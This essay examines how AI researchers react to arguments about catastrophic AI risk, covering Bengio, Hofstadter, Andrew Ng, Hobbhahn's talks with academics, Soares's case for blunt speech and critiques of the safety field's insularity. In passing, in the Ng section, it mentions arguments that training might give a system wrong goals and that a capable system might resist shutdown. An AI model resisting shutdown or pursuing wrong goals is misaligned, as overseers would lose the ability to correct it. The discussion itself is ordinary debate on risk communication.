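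But the new evidence could explain much of the change without any defensiveness. Suppose a researcher thinks human-level AI would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the researcher's estimate of the chance that such AI arrives within 20 years rises from 5 to 90 percent, about as much as Bengio's did, the estimated risk over that period rises from 0.5 to 9 percent, even though the researcher thinks the technology is no more dangerous than before.

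A better sign of defensiveness is that between 2019 and 2022 Bengio accepted an argument without asking what it meant for his own research. He seems to have avoided that question more than answered it badly. Even this evidence has a weakness, because Bengio was describing his old opinion after he had decided it was wrong. People who reject their former views often look for a psychological cause, and someone who had stopped believing in AI risk might describe their earlier alarm in much the same way.

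Bengio acknowledges that biases probably still affect him, and he asks people with strong opinions on either side to examine the emotions behind their views. He also has a motive to doubt the danger, since he says in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

### A threat that did not lead to rejection

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had believed for decades that computers were hundreds of years from approaching the human mind, and had publicly criticised earlier GPT models. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* contains a transcript of a 2023 interview in which he described the collapse of his core beliefs as traumatic. The latest systems made him feel "diminished" and "extremely inferior". He thought AI could conceivably destroy humanity, and said he hated the idea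 and thought about it every day.

Hofstadter accepted this idea even though it threatened his sense of himself, so such a threat is not always enough to make people reject an idea. The evidence may have been too strong for him to reject, since Kunda's account says people can't believe whatever they like. He may also have resisted for a while, at least in public. The person who posted the transcript says Hofstadter had been expressing similar fears in private since at least 2014. The threat also differed from the one Bengio described, because Hofstadter was grieving for human uniqueness and did not have to see himself as having helped create the danger.

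### Andrew Ng's rejection

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who has founded several AI companies, considered the arguments and rejected them. In June 2023 he wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, although he respected Bengio and Hinton, who had just signed a public warning about it. He then sought out people who were worried and asked how they thought it could happen. Some feared that a malicious person would use AI to make a biological weapon. Others feared that AI would inadvertently drive humans extinct, as humans have done to other species.

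In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published that October in his newsletter, The Batch, Ng found the arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they came down to "it could happen". He said he couldn't disprove them, just as he couldn't prove that radio signals from Earth won't lead aliens to find and destroy us.

This is a reasoned objection. Anyone can say that a disaster could happen, whether or not it is likely, so that claim alone is almost no evidence that one is likely. Ng also looked for people who disagreed with him, which someone trying to avoid a threatening idea would be less likely to do. But in his letter he doesn't discuss why training might give a system the wrong goal, or why a capable system might resist being shut down, so readers can't tell whether he had heard these more specific arguments and found them vague too.

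Ng has interests in the matter. He complained that fear of extinction was putting school students off AI, and his example came from a company in which his investment fund held a stake. He also opposed licensing rules that he thought would hurt open-source developers. He suggested that some of his opponents gained attention, donations or campaign money, but accepted that many were sincere. Neither his interests nor his opponents' motives settle whether his objection is right.

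Ng has not changed his mind. In September 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he also considered the warnings a publicity campaign meant to shape regulation. AI has improved greatly since 2023, but that alone doesn't make him stubborn. Rapid progress could prove Bengio's main objection wrong, because it was that human-level AI was far away. Ng objected that nobody had given a convincing account of how extinction would happen, and more capable systems don't provide one by themselves.

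### Marius Hobbhahn's conversations with academics

Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, talked to other academics about AI risk during his master's degree and doctorate in Germany. His *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) draws on 100 to 200 conversations, depending on what counts as one. They ranged from brief chats beside a conference poster to talks for research groups, and most were with doctoral students.

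People were more open than he had expected, but they disliked alarm. They took him less seriously when he began with extinction, and more of them wanted to hear the rest when he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see what happens inside a large model or to keep control of one. He also did better once he stopped trying to convince people and instead explained why some researchers worry. He thinks people feel freer to reach their own conclusions when nobody is trying to persuade them. The change also made him a better listener, because he no longer treated each objection as an obstacle.

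Professors and postdoctoral researchers dismissed the problem more often than students did, and Hobbhahn gives three possible explanations:

- Their status depends on their current field, so they have a strong motive to carry on with it.
- He was a student with much less experience and power than they had.
- They had worked with machine learning for many years and had seen bursts of excitement come to nothing.

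Only the explanation about status involves identity or self-interest. A professor who gives little weight to a student's opinion may be judging the source, and one who remembers earlier disappointments starts out more doubtful. When asked which senior academics had taken him seriously, Hobbhahn said it seemed to depend strongly on whether they expected AI to transform the world soon, which best fits the explanation about experience. However, he had talked to only a handful of professors, and he warns readers not to treat the pattern as strong evidence. In Gates's interviews, by contrast, the researchers who accepted the arguments tended to be the more successful ones.

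Few people changed what they worked on, even when they agreed the problem was serious. Academics need publications to keep their careers, and they knew AI safety research might be harder to publish. Some preferred to relabel their existing project as safety research, as Hobbhahn admits he once did. Incentives seem to have affected these people's conduct much more than their beliefs.

In a later review of the post, Hobbhahn wrote that people had become much more receptive, though by then he was talking more to lawmakers, journalists and campaigners than to academics. He estimated that "probably still less than 1 in 10" meaningfully changed what they did. He had found that people are easily frightened by the blunt, nontechnical idea of building something smarter than ourselves without knowing how to control it.

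His record is limited evidence about tone. He judged people's reactions himself, he didn't assign the openings at random, and his listeners may have been polite. He also gained experience while AI became more impressive, so he can't tell which made his conversations easier. He wrote the post in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, when many academics had never heard the arguments. By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026). Openings that sounded outlandish in 2022 may no longer sound that way.

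### The case for speaking bluntly

Nate Soares, who gave the talk at Harvard, recommends almost the opposite. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief, and then treat the belief as shameful. He says they are more likely to treat the danger as serious and sensible to discuss if the speaker does. He especially criticizes people who fear extinction but talk to politicians only about milder risks that they expect to be better received.

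His best argument is that this kind of caution looks dishonest. His example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He asks why supporters who believed that everyone might die would propose paperwork. Opponents treated the bill as an ordinary attempt to regulate a growing industry, and he thinks its contents gave them reason to. A listener who hears only about the milder risks also can't judge the argument that actually worries the speaker.

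One of the bill's drafters drew the opposite lesson from its veto, that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares admits that each of them could fit the outcome to what they already believed, so it did not favour either view.

Soares instead cites the praise that he and Yudkowsky received for their book. They approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But Soares reports that "most people who work in AI declined to comment". They may have been busy, worried about their employers, or unconvinced by the book. Whatever the reason, his evidence is weakest for ML practitioners, and praise from national security professionals is little help in predicting how engineers would react to hearing that their own field may kill everyone.

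Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on social media that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the same thread, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, says the resignation largely set off a new round of warnings. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

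If Coxon is right about his former colleagues, blunt speech by one insider can make it safer for others to say what they already think. It may not change the minds of those who disagree, because a sceptic can credit a blunt insider's testimony and still reject the forecast. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, defended Coxon against personal attacks. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) valued what Coxon had revealed about thinking inside the companies, but considered parts of the warning speculative or outside Coxon's expertise.

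### Plain speech and respect

Soares and Hobbhahn disagree less than their advice suggests. In a footnote to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares explains that courage means naming the real problem plainly, and that one can do this politely. His model speaker tells a senator that they don't have to agree, says what the evidence seems to show, and offers to discuss it or work together on something else. Hobbhahn does discuss extinction, which many of his conversations reached after about half an hour, and his poster mentioned catastrophic outcomes. He found that admitting experts are highly uncertain was clearly more persuasive than announcing that we are all going to die.

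Advocates still differ on what to say first. Hobbhahn's order lets practitioners start with claims they can check, which matters if they distrust the speaker, but some listeners never get to the conclusion. One reader of his post warned that if advocates avoid talking about extinction, academics will keep confusing AI safety with topics such as self-driving cars.

Researchers and advocates may also differ on how certain to sound. In the discussion below Soares's essay, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris objected that speakers shouldn't treat a belief as obvious when their audience finds it contentious. Listeners then wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots, and they lose an easy chance to say, "Actually, that's not obvious. Why do you think so?" Soares agreed that speakers should consider what listeners believe and not talk down to them. However, he also suggests asking dismissive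 people what they think they know that Nobel laureates and leading researchers don't. An ML practitioner could answer by naming LeCun, and would probably feel insulted by the question.

Another participant pointed out that people can speak plainly only if their opinion is simple. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent may also fear that a badly planned halt to AI development would make things worse. That person can't honestly just say that development should stop, so it isn't cowardice for them to give a complicated answer.

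Some advocates want to go further than Soares and condemn people as well as describe the danger. In another copy of the discussion, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller calls for moral stigma against everyone who leads, funds or works in the industry. He argues that stigma helped defeat slavery and discourage the use of landmines. Other participants reply that a person can do something terrible without being evil, and that talk of evil makes it harder to think clearly.

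The argument became heated after someone mentioned Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews in the Holocaust. An alignment researcher at OpenAI wrote that he did his job because he took AI risk very seriously, and that he welcomed different opinions but drew the line at Nazi comparisons. He still accepted the danger, but the comparison made him less willing to talk to the people who had made it, much as hostile criticism made people dislike the critic in the experiments on prejudice.

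Politeness can't remove the threat altogether. If an AI risk argument is right, some of the people listening to it are helping to cause a disaster, and a speaker who answers their questions honestly will eventually have to say so.

### The charge of insularity

Some academics distrust AI safety advocates no matter how they word their arguments. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares her colleagues' reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes her alongside David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, who says that until quite recently most academics dismissed AI safety as "very fringe". Krueger has also written that some established researchers place the users of LessWrong, an online forum popular in the field, on the peak of "mount stupid",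 where people know little but feel certain.

The complaint is partly about how the AI safety field works. Many of its researchers live in the same few cities, share friends and partners, and depend on a small group of funders connected with effective altruism. They often publish on their own forums instead of at conferences, and academics who study language models say newcomers reinvent existing methods. One group of critics warns that researchers worried about AI may read too much into signs of misbehaviour, as scientists did fifty years ago when they thought they had taught apes to use language.

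Defenders reply that the field has to move quickly. Hobbhahn says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in AI is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, finds it much easier to work with people he already knows than to assess strangers. AI safety researchers also had little choice but to form their own community in the years when universities took no interest.

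This explains why the field became insular, but it doesn't give an outsider a reason to trust its conclusions. If ten researchers have the same friends, funders and reading list, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent judgements. Someone who leaves such a group could also lose their job, home and social life, which gives members a strong motive to keep believing in the danger. An academic who discounts the group's opinion for these reasons may distrust the source without being defensive about their own identity. Work they can check would help such a person. Hobbhahn found that academics tended to ignore blog posts but took papers seriously, even ones that no journal had reviewed.

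### Choosing arguments for their reception

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, by Gates and Burns, reported which materials researchers preferred. One reader worried that gentler introductions might win people over but lead them to work on problems with little bearing on extinction. Another reader, in *Do you plan on doing any research into the cruxes of disagreement*, saw in the study a "risky presupposition" that the arguments were correct and only their framing needed work. This reader thought it more important to find out why knowledgeable researchers disagreed, and suspected that advocates gave them too little credit. Gates replied that the interviews had asked researchers for those reasons.

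Another exchange was about whether this kind of persuasion is honest. One participant suggested starting with ideas that researchers would readily accept, then giving them some months to think about the implications before presenting the argument about extinction. Another found this alarming because the method would work just as well for a false conclusion. The first participant replied that nobody had proposed saying anything untrue, that sceptics were welcome to use the same method, and that the truth should have the advantage if both sides did.

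That reply is right about order and wording. A teacher who begins with the easiest step deceives nobody, as long as the later steps follow. The reply is less convincing about which arguments to use. Suppose an advocate knows ten arguments for AI risk, thinks only two are sound, and finds that researchers most enjoy three of the others. The advocate could present those three without saying anything false, but listeners would assume they were hearing the advocate's real reasons. Those who learned otherwise would be right to discount whatever the advocate told them next.

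Advocates can therefore choose the order, examples and speaker to suit their audience, but they should use the arguments that they themselves found persuasive. Identity-affirming framing, such as telling engineers that the problem needs their skills, is likewise honest if the speaker believes it. A speaker who thinks engineering won't be enough and that companies ought to stop should say so, so that the engineers don't leave believing they have agreed to something milder.
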